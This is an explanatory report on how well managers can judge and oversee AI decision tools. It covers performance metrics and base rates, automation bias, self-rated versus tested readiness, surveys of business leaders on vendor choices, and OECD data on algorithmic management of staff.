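# How prepared managers are to evaluate AI decision tools, and what training does for oversight

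## What a manager must know to judge an AI decision tool

An AI decision tool is software that produces scores, recommendations or decisions for the daily running of an organisation. A restaurant chain may use one to draw up next week's shifts from a forecast of customer numbers. A recruiter may use one to rank four hundred applicants, then read only the top forty applications. A hospital may use one to highlight suspect regions on head scans and estimate the probability of bleeding in each scan, which a radiologist or emergency doctor considers before deciding on treatment. Managers often choose these tools, approve the purchase and answer for the results, and many of them have no technical background. Their ability to tell a good tool from a bad one affects workers, job applicants and patients.

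Evaluating an AI decision tool, which is a separate job from supervising it, means judging whether it works well enough for a particular task in a particular place. Much of this has to happen before anyone signs a contract, when the buyer may have little more than performance figures and a vendor demonstration on cases the vendor has picked or prepared. A more careful buyer also runs a local validation, which tests the tool on the organisation's own cases against answers the organisation trusts.

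Oversight begins once the tool is running. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something goes wrong. According to the paper, people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the power to take it. In its hospital example, several people share the work. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient, a system designer checks results across many patients for declining performance, and a compliance officer can order retraining. But careful supervision cannot make up for buying a bad tool. If most of its alerts are false, even an attentive supervisor will spend the day dismissing them.

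### What the performance figures mean

Most performance figures come from comparing a tool's output with the ground truth, a set of answers that somebody has decided to treat as correct. For a head scan, the ground truth might be the diagnosis that three senior radiologists agreed on. Hiring has no ground truth that reliable. If a developer uses a firm's past hiring decisions, a tool can score perfectly by copying the firm's recruiters, including their mistakes. A buyer should find out who supplied the answers before looking at any percentage.

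Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to find that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real cases. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, but the two can differ greatly.

A hypothetical tool reviews 1,000 cases, 50 of which it should flag. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%, so it flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

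| | Real case | Not a real case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts are right, which gives a positive predictive value of about 30%. The tool still gives the correct answer on 895 of the 1,000 cases, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 89.5% accuracy. When real cases are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how rare they are. A program that never raised an alert would be correct on 950 of these cases, or 95%, but would miss all 50 real ones.

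Positive predictive value also moves with the base rate, the share of real cases among all cases:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the seller tests the same tool on a sample of 1,000 cases, half of them real. It raises 400 true alerts and 50 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 89%. In a workplace where one case in a hundred is real, the same tool raises 8 true alerts and 99 false ones per thousand cases, and its positive predictive value falls to about 7%. A seller can therefore quote an accurate figure that is of no use to a buyer whose workplace has far fewer real cases than the test sample.

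Many tools produce a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alerts. AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the tool gives a random real case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the invented tool's only two scores were "alert" and "no alert", its AUC would be 0.85, counting ties as half, which sounds respectable even though seven in ten of its alerts are wrong. AUC is useful for comparing two tools on the same cases, but it doesn't account for the base rate or the threshold the buyer will use.

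So a buyer should ask for the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold the tool will use, how many real cases and how many others were in the test, and where the cases and the ground truth came from. With an estimate of the local base rate, the buyer can then estimate how many alerts the tool will raise and how many real cases it will find and miss. In the example, staff would face 135 alerts per thousand cases. At ten minutes each, they would spend more than 22 hours checking alerts to find 40 real cases, and the tool would miss another 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on current practice. A ward whose nurses already find 45 of the 50 has little reason to replace their checks with the tool.

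### Automation bias and complacency

All these figures describe the tool running alone, but in most workplaces a person reads its output and decides what to do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2025 study, ChatBench by Chang and colleagues, in which an AI's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of a person working with it.

Automation bias is one reason for the gap. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine instead of checking carefully for themselves. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts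 on bad advice without checking it against other sources. With the invented tool, a nurse might start treatment on one of the 95 false alerts although the patient's chart rules the condition out. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when one of the 10 patients the tool missed has plain symptoms and nobody looks. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for assessing clinical decision software, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the habit behind this second error, in which staff take silence or a low score as positive reassurance. The habit is understandable, because the invented tool is right in 855 of the 865 cases it doesn't flag, almost 99%.

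Complacency means checking a tool's output less than its known reliability warrants. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a scale for measuring the tendency, it usually involves a person monitoring an automated system less often than a reasonable standard requires and performing worse as a result. Researchers disagree about where complacency ends and automation bias begins, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* makes a distinction that is more useful to a manager. In weak automation bias, which resembles complacency, people follow the tool without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to reach. In strong automation bias, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the tool anyway. More time for checking could plausibly help with the weak kind, but it would do little for people who already know of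 the contrary evidence.

The problem remains even when a tool is more accurate. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti cite found that higher accuracy strengthens users' trust, and that people often stop examining the output of a system they see as highly reliable. People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Staff who have dismissed many false alerts, for example, may well dismiss the next true one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They argue that trust ratings reveal neither, since a person can trust a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

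### Why confidence is not a measure of skill

Researchers can survey managers, including directors and vice presidents, about how able they feel to evaluate or oversee AI, which measures self-rated readiness. A questionnaire about confidence cannot measure tested readiness, which is how well people detect a tool's errors when the researchers know the right answers.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives examples of typical self-rating items. Its 121 participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on statements about AI, including that they could choose the most appropriate AI product for a particular task. Their average over seven items was 5.17, above the midpoint of 4. On an eighth, negatively worded item, 15 people agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues, a common result when readers skip the word "never". A high score on such a scale shows that someone feels able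 to choose, but finding out whether they choose well requires a task with a right answer.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's self-ratings with their scores on an objective test of AI knowledge, and found almost no relation between the two. The correlation was .055, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% interval from −.047 to .156. The evidence is thin because all three studies come from one research programme, and the largest, which carries 77% of the weight, reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other.

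*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found that self-ratings correlate only weakly with test results. In the study, 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan rated their own AI literacy and took a multiple-choice test set in realistic classroom situations. Correlations between the parts of the two measures ranged from .07 to .24. Teachers' ratings of their own ability to evaluate AI correlated at only .10 with their tested grasp of what AI can do. The mismatch went in both directions. One group of 43 rated themselves high but scored lower, and another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average, so subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's answer would not correct a confidence survey.

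Some self-reports track performance better. Lau and colleagues, whose work Verí reviews, wrote 13 items about critical thinking while using AI, including how people verify its answers. Participants who scored higher were more accurate when they judged factual claims with an AI's help. Asking people what they do may be more useful than asking how capable they feel. However, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-ratings, including those of how they monitor their own thinking, predicted neither their handling of an AI nor their results.

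### Does knowing more about AI improve self-judgement?

Recent evidence does not show that people who know more about AI judge their own performance with it more accurately, and it weakly suggests that they judge it less accurately. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026 under a new title), 246 people in the United States solved 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13 right but believed they had got about 17 right. They also rated their confidence after each answer. The researchers calculated an AUC of .62 for these ratings, which means that given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, confidence was higher on the right one only about 62% of the time.

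In a second experiment, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates and added a group without AI. The 245 people with ChatGPT scored 13.3 on average and estimated 17.1, while the 207 without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four points, which fits poorly with the headline of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first experiment found a larger bias with AI, but its comparison group came from older research by another team.

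Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more, with correlations of .21 and .20 in the two experiments. Fernandes and colleagues call such correlations small and acknowledge that participants reported their own AI knowledge. Self-reporting is a serious weakness here, because someone who is generous in every self-assessment will claim both a good knowledge of AI and a high score, and that habit alone could produce the correlation. The participants were also solving puzzles with a 2024 chatbot, a task quite different from choosing scheduling software.

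The teacher study gives conflicting accounts of how AI education relates to overestimation. Zhang and colleagues report in their results that only teachers with some AI education overestimated themselves, but say in their discussion that overestimation was milder in that group than among the rest. The pattern may differ when knowledge is tested rather than claimed. In a study of 800 adults in Israel, Verí, Klein-Avraham and colleagues found that people who scored higher on questions about how to interpret AI-generated information trusted generative AI less, though lower trust does not show that they judged themselves accurately.

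### What a test of skill would look like

A test of oversight needs realistic cases with known answers and a tool whose advice is wrong on some of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with radiologists in which 12 of 50 mammograms came with a wrong suggestion. For a manager, the cases might be past job applications or shift plans. Some should carry false alerts and others should contain real problems that the tool did not flag, because a test with only false alerts would not measure whether managers catch problems the tool misses.

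The examiner should count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because a person who accepted every output of the invented tool would be right 89.5% of the time with no skill. It also helps to hold back the answers until the end. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was correct, received feedback after each judgement and steadily improved. That is good for training but makes present skill harder to measure.

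To test managers on the buying decision, assessors could give them a sales sheet that lists accuracy and AUC, tell them how common real cases are in their workplace, and ask how many alerts to expect in a week and which figures are missing. There is some reason to build such tests around the job. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found that in a US Navy robotics training programme, a simulated work scenario gave more information about applied skill than general AI-literacy tests did. Among the 24 publications at the centre of the review, Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Those skills include limiting what an agent may access, recovering from its mistakes and checking independently that it did the work.

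## Surveys of business leaders on choosing AI vendors, 2024 to 2026

General Assembly, which sells courses in technology and AI, has asked business leaders in the United States and Britain three times whether they know enough to make decisions about AI vendors. In October 2024, 61% thought they did. The share rose to 74% in September 2025 and 83% in April 2026. All three figures are self-ratings, and respondents did not have to check a vendor's claims or pick the better of two tools.

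The survey question is also broad. In General Assembly's *Most Leaders Have No AI Training*, the press release for the 2024 survey, 39% said they lacked the knowledge to make decisions about "hiring vendors that use AI". That could mean buying software that ranks job applicants, or hiring an advertising agency whose staff use a chatbot. The later releases refer to "AI-related vendor decisions", which is about as broad.

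The vendor question apparently allowed only yes or no, since the 39% and 61% in 2024 add up to 100%. The question about data protection used a graded scale. In General Assembly's 2025 release, *Corporate Leaders Are Increasingly Upskilling for AI, but Major Skills Gaps Remain*, 57% were very or extremely confident that they could use AI without compromising company data, and another 30% were only somewhat confident. Many of the 74% who said yes on vendors might have chosen "somewhat" if it had been an option.

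The three surveys also reached different people:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 10–23 October | 4 September | 8 April |
| Respondents | 393 (380 in later releases) | 271 | 524 |
| Ranks | US vice presidents; UK directors and vice presidents | Same as 2024 | Directors, vice presidents and chief officers |
| Firms under 100 staff | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Know enough for AI vendor decisions | 61% | 74% | 83% |
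| Have attended any AI training, as first published | 42% | 62% | 79% |
| Same, as restated in 2026 | 52% | 69% | n/a |

### How much of the rise is real

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these increases. If each survey were a simple random sample, the 13-point rise between 2024 and 2025 would have a margin of error of about seven points, and the nine-point rise that followed would have a margin of about six. But these margins don't account for changes in who was surveyed, and there are clear signs of such a change.

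The clearest changes are in the training figures in the last two rows of the table. General Assembly's *Business Leaders Still Primarily Use AI for Simple Tasks* (2026) puts training attendance at 52% for 2024 and 69% for 2025, which is ten and seven points above the figures published earlier. The share of leaders who encouraged their teams to use AI in 2024 also rose, from 55% to 60%, as did the share whose company offered AI training specifically for leaders in 2025, from 47% to 55%. General Assembly probably dropped the smallest firms from the old samples to match its new minimum of 100 employees. Small firms are less likely to offer training. In General Assembly's *Leaders are gaining ground on AI skills* (2025), 38% of firms with fewer than 100 staff offered leadership training, compared with 56% of those with 1,000 or more. However, the 2026 release gives the earlier samples as 380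 and 271 people, which add up to the 651 reported in the 2025 release, and it contains no explanation of the change.

It also does not restate the vendor answers, so the 83% has no earlier figure on the same basis. A rough correction is possible for 2025. That year, 57% of the leaders who felt able to make vendor decisions reported having leadership-specific training, compared with 19% of those who did not feel able. These figures combine to 47% of the whole sample, exactly the share whose company offered such training, so the question was probably about availability rather than attendance. About 90% of leaders with access to training therefore felt able to make vendor decisions, compared with about 60% of those without it. Applying those two rates to the restated training share of 55% gives a little over 76% for 2025, which would cut the latest rise from nine points to about seven.

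This correction ignores rank and department, and both matter. General Assembly's *New survey finds solving the AI skills gap starts at the top* (2024) reports that 79% of IT leaders felt equipped to evaluate AI vendors, but only 26% of finance and accounting executives did. If a tenth of all respondents were IT leaders instead of finance executives, the overall figure would rise by about five points. Britons were also more confident than Americans, at 70% against 59%. The releases don't give the share of respondents from each department or country for any of the three years, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the mix changed.

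The mix of ranks changed in 2026, when US directors and chief officers joined the survey. Among directors, 85% felt confident about protecting company data, compared with 58% of vice presidents. Directors were also more confident about vendor decisions, according to *93% of leaders encourage AI use. Few use it strategically*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer that promotes the survey. Including US directors therefore probably raised the 83%.

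A poll by an unrelated company found a smaller increase. In SmarterX's *Who's Confident with AI?*, 49% of professionals rated their confidence in evaluating AI technology as high or very high, up from 43% in 2025. SmarterX, which offers AI education, recruited most of its 2,109 respondents through its own website, newsletter, podcast and webinars. It acknowledges in its *2026 State of AI for Business Report* (2026) that they may understand AI better than the wider industry does. SmarterX also widened the 2026 survey from marketing to business in general. Even among these respondents, only 46% of directors and 42% of vice presidents reported high confidence.

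Another 42% of SmarterX's respondents chose "medium". Adding them to the 49% gives 91%, so the 83% who said yes to General Assembly could easily include many people with only medium confidence. Leaders probably grew more confident between 2024 and 2026, since both series rose, but changes in the sample may explain a good part of General Assembly's 22-point rise.

### Does training explain the confidence?

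The most striking result in the 2026 survey concerns leaders who had attended AI training designed for leaders. Of these, 97% felt they knew enough to make vendor decisions, and General Assembly compares them with the 83% of all respondents who felt the same. But the 83% includes the trained leaders, so the comparison understates the gap. The figure for everyone else takes a few steps to recover:

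- 67% of leaders said their company offered the training, and 88% of those had attended. 0.67 × 0.88 = 0.59, so 59% of all respondents attended and 41% did not.
- 97% of the attenders said yes. 0.59 × 0.97 = 0.57, so they supply 57 of the 83 percentage points.
- The other 26 points come from the 41% who did not attend. 26 ÷ 41 = 0.63, so about 63% of them said yes.

In numbers of people, that is roughly:

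| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended leadership training | 300 | 9 | 309 |
| Did not attend | 135 | 80 | 215 |
| Total | 435 | 89 | 524 |

The 63% could be anything from 60% to 65% because the published percentages are rounded. It also depends on the 59% attendance figure, which may be a little low. General Assembly's *Lead the AI evolution* (2026) puts attendance over the past year at 55% for vice presidents and 80% for directors, which would fit a somewhat higher overall share. If 65% had attended, the yes rate among the rest would be 57%. Either way, the gap between the two groups is at least 30 points, more than twice the 14 points that the press release implies.

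The press release describes this as a correlation, but the company's article, published the same day, says "Training changes outcomes." The survey cannot support that causal claim, because nobody randomly assigned leaders to training or questioned the same people before and after a course.

Of the 215 leaders who did not attend AI training, about 173 had none available and only about 42 turned down an offer. So the comparison is largely between employers that run AI courses for their leaders and employers that don't. A company that pays for such courses may well have bought more AI tools already, and it may have lawyers and a procurement team who check contracts. A director there could truthfully say they know enough to make vendor decisions even if they learned nothing on a course.

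Selection may also occur within a company. The director who already chooses its software is an obvious person to send on an AI course, and someone who enjoys the subject is more likely to accept. Department alone can produce differences this large. The 53-point gap between IT and finance in 2024 was wider than the gap between trained and untrained leaders in 2026, and 58% of respondents that year had never attended any AI training.

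A course could also raise confidence without raising skill. Verí's review found almost no relation between people's ratings of their own AI knowledge and their test scores, so a rise in self-ratings is poor evidence of a rise in test scores. Directly below the 2024 vendor figures, General Assembly advertised a four-hour workshop for leaders that covered uses of generative AI and an introduction to writing prompts. It promised to "bolster confidence in making decisions related to AI deployment". The description doesn't mention false positive rates or how to test a tool on the buyer's own cases.

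Other answers in the 2026 survey fit poorly with leaders' confidence about choosing AI vendors. Although 83% felt able to make vendor decisions, only 68% said they understood how to use AI without compromising company data. At least 15% of respondents therefore felt able to choose a vendor without claiming to know how to keep data safe, which is one of the first things a buyer has to check. Only 52% had a rubric (a written set of criteria) for judging whether staff use AI well. Such a rubric doesn't test vendors, but having one is evidence of what leaders do. Among leaders with the special training, 71% had one, well below the 97% who felt ready to buy.

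General Assembly has a commercial interest in the result. Its brochure *The state of AI-adoption* includes the 39% who felt unready in 2024 and ends with a catalogue of courses, among them a three-day "accelerator" for leaders. A low figure for untrained leaders and a high one for trained leaders both help to sell those courses. That is no reason to think the company invented its numbers, and its chief executive, Daniele Grassi, warned in the 2026 release that "comfort doesn't equal capability". But it is a reason for somebody else to repeat the survey and add a test. A company with more applicants than places could draw lots for the first course, then ask both those who attended and those still waiting to find the faults in a set of vendor documents. Randomised trials that gave trained professionals wrong AI advice have measured skill directly like this, though on tasks other than buying.

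### What HR chiefs and other buyers report

Heads of human resources (HR) have much less confidence in managers than the leaders in General Assembly's survey had in themselves. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) reported that only 8% of HR leaders believed their managers had the skills to use AI effectively. *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture* (Meinen and Mulherin) describes a 2026 Gallup survey in which half of 102 chief human resources officers had little or no confidence in their managers' ability to guide employees on using AI.

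General Assembly's 83% and Gartner's 8% measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that managers are overconfident. General Assembly asked directors and more senior people about their own purchasing decisions. Gartner's figure is the share of HR leaders who said that managers in general had the skills to use AI well. It is not the share of managers who have those skills, since an HR leader who thought half the company's managers were competent might still have said that managers lacked them. The HR leaders' answers are also opinions. They are not rating themselves, but they may rarely see how a warehouse manager or a head of finance picks software.

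*AI Adoption Is Outpacing Leadership Readiness* (2026), from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, reports that an even lower share of organisations, 3%, described their leaders as "highly prepared" to manage AI-enabled ways of working. The survey had 80 respondents, so 3% is two people. Nearly half chose "moderately prepared", and many of them might have answered yes to a yes-or-no question.

Two polls covered managers' experience of leading teams that use AI, but not how they choose vendors. According to HR Dive, a trade news site, 43% of managers in a July 2026 survey by the job site Indeed and the pollster YouGov felt poorly equipped, or not equipped at all, to lead staff with AI expertise. The survey covered 300 people who make hiring decisions and more than 1,000 job seekers. Among managers who already led staff who turn to AI by default, almost nine in ten felt able to do so, perhaps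 because experience helps or because companies give such teams to managers who are comfortable with AI. A later HR Dive article described the 43% as unequipped to lead "AI transformation", which is a much broader claim. Gartner (2026) found that only 14% of 1,973 managers faced no challenges in getting their teams to use AI effectively. Another 2026 survey, of British managers, covers their own training and their companies' AI policies.

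Estimates of how much training managers get vary as widely as estimates of their readiness. In August 2025, 14% of organisations in a Gartner survey of 114 HR leaders reported helping managers work generative AI into their daily tasks. A month later, 47% of General Assembly's respondents said their companies offered AI training for leaders. Among Gallup's HR chiefs, 57% were providing AI training for managers. Meinen and Mulherin do not report whether the HR chiefs who provided training had more confidence in their managers than those who did not, which would have helped check General Assembly's claim. They argue that training alone is unlikely to be enough because managers already have too much to do.

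Wording can produce large differences in survey results even within one corporate group. Two days after General Assembly's 2026 release, its parent company, the recruitment firm Adecco Group, published *Global Study Finds Widening Gap Between AI Ambition and Workforce Readiness* (2026). In this study of 2,000 top executives in 13 countries, only 22% were "highly confident" that their organisations were developing future-ready capabilities in the workforce.

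Polls of technology buyers come closer to the purchasing decision. In a survey commissioned by Dataiku (2026), which sells an AI platform, 74% of chief information officers said they regretted at least one major AI vendor or platform choice from the previous 18 months. This is not an error rate, because an officer may make many choices in that time and may regret one because of its price. Still, choosing technology is their job, and in General Assembly's first survey IT leaders were far more confident about vendors than finance executives were.

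*Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey by the Hoffman Agency, a public relations firm, of 450 senior technology buyers in Britain, the United States, France and Germany. Of these buyers, 78% said that many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare, and 61% were unsure which products were credible. When they could not verify claims, 37% said their organisations favoured larger or more established suppliers, which means judging the seller instead of the tool. Asked what increases their confidence in a supplier, 41% named customer case studies with measurable outcomes and 36% named independent validation. Case studies are easier for a seller to arrange than independent validation, because vendors choose which customers appear in them.

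## Managers who already use software to direct, rate and dismiss staff

Many managers supervise software that somebody else chose. Head office's scheduling program may fill in a shop manager's rota, and a system bought years earlier may send a call-centre supervisor a daily ranking of staff. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results of a survey of managers in this position by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It uses the term "algorithmic management" for software that does all or part of a task that human managers traditionally did.

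The polling company Ipsos interviewed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone between June and August 2024, at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The researchers sampled by firm size and sector and weighted the answers to represent each country's firms. With about 1,000 managers per country on average, the margin of sampling error for a national figure is around three percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. A bigger weakness is that each manager answered for a whole firm but may not know which tools other departments use or whether anyone audits them.

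### What the managers were counting

The researchers asked about 15 uses of software, which OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a short brief on the survey, sorts into three types:

| Type of tool | Uses | US | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating schedules; allocating activities; assigning clients to workers; giving task instructions | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
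| Monitoring | Completion of work; working time; speed; content or tone of conversations, calls or emails; location; fatigue or alertness; health and safety | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | Setting targets; rewarding good performance; sanctioning poor performance; keeping a leaderboard | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| At least one of the 15 | | 90% | 79% | 40% |

Many of these tools do not use AI. The OECD's definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock that only logs hours would seem to count. The European Union's AI Act applies only to the tools that use AI, which are probably a small share. Tech Policy Press' *We need better data on workplace AI* cites a 2024 survey of human resources professionals in which 26% reported using some form of AI, mostly for recruitment. Of those, 10% said their firms had AI-enabled monitoring,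 which is under 3% of everyone surveyed.

Neither recruitment nor dismissal is among the 15 uses. The nearest is sanctioning poor performance, which 14% of firms across the six countries did with software, compared with 23% that used it to reward good performance. The European total owes much more to routine functions. In the four European countries, 44% of firms tracked working time with software and 40% tracked whether work was complete, but only 15% tracked its speed and 5% tracked fatigue or alertness. These figures appear in a study for the European Parliament by De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, which also compares the OECD's survey with others from the same year. The differences are very large:

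| | Firms using it (OECD) | Workplaces using it (EU safety agency) | Workers affected (Eurofound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 81% | 19.9% | 37.1% |
| Germany | 78% | 16.5% | 38.1% |
| Italy | 76% | 7.7% | 47.3% |
| Spain | 78% | 12.0% | 41.9% |

The third column comes from workers' reports to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, so it need not match the share of firms. The first two columns come from employers and ought to be closer. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wording. The safety agency asked whether "machines, systems or computers" monitor performance or automatically allocate tasks and shifts, while the OECD asked about software that even partially automates such work. Firm size explains much less of the gap. The safety agency included workplaces with as few as five employees, but even among the large companies in its survey, only 28% used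 such tools. The OECD's longer list of examples probably matters too, because a manager who hears 15 of them has more chances to recognise one.

The number of tools per firm is also oddly distributed in the American answers. According to OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few firms with any tools had fewer than eight. European firms most often had three to five, and most Japanese adopters had just one. If American firms had bought their tools one at a time, more of them should have fewer than eight. The pattern could come from large software packages that bundle scheduling, time tracking and appraisal, or from managers who got into the habit of answering yes. They did not answer yes to everything, though. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the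 trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, reports that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan.

### Better decisions, by the managers' own account

Among managers who use the tools, 60% said the quality of their own decisions had improved. The OECD links this to having more information, deciding faster and having more autonomy. A store manager who approves a rota in five minutes instead of spending an afternoon writing it saves time, but the rota is better only if it matches staff to customers more closely or treats the staff better. The survey recorded managers' impressions and did not measure how their decisions turned out. Such impressions can be too generous, as ChatGPT users' estimates of their own scores were in the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues.

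Among users, 60% reported better decisions and 64% had at least one concern about the tools, so at least 24% must have reported both. These answers are compatible, since a program may save a manager hours every week but leave that manager unable to explain to an employee why it cut her shifts.

The researchers asked about five possible problems: bias, unclear accountability, logic that managers cannot follow, poor protection of workers' health, and workers not knowing that the software is in use. Unclear accountability for wrong decisions was cited most often, at 28%. Suppose a scheduling program leaves a shop short of staff on a Saturday. The shop manager approved the rota, head office set the staffing targets, and a vendor built the forecast. If nobody has settled who is responsible, each can assume that another is checking. A manager who expects to be blamed for overruling the program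 but not for following it also has a reason to follow it, even when the rota looks wrong.

Another 27% said that they could not easily follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. This makes errors harder to notice, although how much harder depends on the task. A manager who doesn't know how a program forecasts customer numbers can still compare last week's forecast with last week's till receipts. A performance rating is much harder to check, because no later event reveals that an employee ranked eleventh should have been fourth. A manager who cannot see how the software produced the ranking has little else to go on. Opaque logic is therefore a more serious problem for evaluation tools, which are far more common in the US than in Europe or Japan.

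The 27% is also self-reported and could be too low, because it includes only managers who realise that they do not understand the tool. Some of the other 73% may believe a simple explanation, such as "it ranks people by sales", when the software also uses returns, absences or customer ratings.

The third concern, inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health, also stood at 27%. Checking a tool's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a program can predict demand perfectly and still fill every shift by having the same person close at midnight and open at six. To catch that, a manager has to check how the schedule affects workers as well as whether it meets its target, and needs permission to change it if it harms them.

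American managers were also more likely than the others to believe that the tools reduce bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase. Yet the US had the largest share of managers reporting concerns. The OECD suggests that concerns are more common with heavy use and with tools that monitor and evaluate staff. That is plausible, since a manager with ten tools has more chances to see one go wrong. A low rate of concern in a country or firm is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, because managers there may simply use less of this software.

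Among managers who used the tools, 60% said the tools had increased their need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data, while 3% said that need had shrunk. A greater need for social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts, was reported by 32%. Among American firms that had adopted no tools, a lack of skills was the second most common reason for not adopting them, after cost. In the other five countries, the second most common reason was staff resistance. The American finding comes from only about a tenth of US firms, but it is a rare case of managers giving a lack of skills as a reason not to use the tools.

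### Guidelines are common, and nobody knows how well they work

Nearly 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one of six measures for governing the software: risk or impact assessments, regular audits of the software, guidelines, an ethics officer or board, a complaint channel, and consultation with workers or their representatives. A manager whose firm had only a complaint channel would therefore count towards the 90%, as would one whose firm regularly audited its software.

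Guidelines were the most common measure, and between 46% and 91% of firms had them. Guidelines may require a manager to review each recommendation before acting on it, but they do not show whether the manager can spot a bad one. A firm would also have counted as having guidelines whether they said only "use the software responsibly" or gave a specific instruction such as "do not issue a warning until you have checked the attendance record yourself".

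Consultation came second, at 63%. Workers can supply information that managers lack. A driver may know, for example, that the route planner ignores a closed bridge. But according to TUAC, the firms mostly consulted managers. TUAC is a union body with an interest in stronger bargaining rights, but its criticism is about who took part, a factual matter that the survey covered. TUAC also cites evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions.

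Audits and impact assessments are the two measures on the list most likely to uncover a faulty tool before it does much damage. The OECD brief gives no separate share for either, but because consultation ranked second, at most about 63% of firms can be carrying out regular audits, and the true share could be far lower. Even firms that do audit may check only data security or legal compliance, and not whether the software rates people correctly.

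A complaint channel works only if workers know that software contributed to the decision. De Micheli and colleagues note that many managers believe their employees know about the tools, while surveys of workers suggest otherwise. A worker who thinks her supervisor wrote the rota will complain to the supervisor, and the people who could fix the program may never learn of the fault.

The OECD did not test whether any of these measures works, and in its brief it calls for research on the question. Comparing firms with and without guidelines would not answer it, because firms probably write guidelines when they have more tools or have already had trouble. Those firms could easily report more problems than firms without guidelines. A better test would introduce a measure at some of a company's sites before others and count how many faulty recommendations managers catch at each site.

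### American polls on raises, layoffs and dismissals

Career websites have polled managers directly about the most serious decisions. In June 2025, Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 American managers with direct reports. Of these, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of that group used it to make decisions about their staff, which comes to about 820 managers, or 61% of the sample. Most of them said they used AI in deciding raises (78%), promotions (77%), layoffs (66%) and terminations (64%).

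Of the managers using AI to manage people, 32% had received formal training in doing so ethically, 43% had received informal guidance, and 24% had neither. The survey question was about ethical use, so even the managers with formal training may not have learned how to check whether an AI's advice is correct.

Some 5% said they let AI make decisions without human input all the time, 16% said they did so often and 24% sometimes. The first two groups are the "more than 1 in 5" in Resume Builder's headline findings, but they amount to about 13% of all the managers surveyed. It is unclear what "without human input" means. Almost all the managers relied mainly on a general-purpose chatbot: ChatGPT for 53%, Microsoft's Copilot for 29% and Google's Gemini for 16%. To dismiss someone using a chatbot, a manager normally has to describe the situation, read the reply and act on it. The respondents may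 have meant that they followed the reply without changing it. They may also have been thinking of small matters, since 97% used AI to create training materials.

A similar poll in July 2026, on another career website, covered 1,000 American managers who worked at companies with more than 500 employees and used AI in decisions about their staff. Of these, 38% had received no training or guidance on using AI ethically in personnel decisions. For layoffs, 43% said they had let AI decide without human review at least occasionally, including 17% who did so often or all the time. More than half (58%) could not confirm that their company had tested the AI for bias, including 35% who did not know whether it had.

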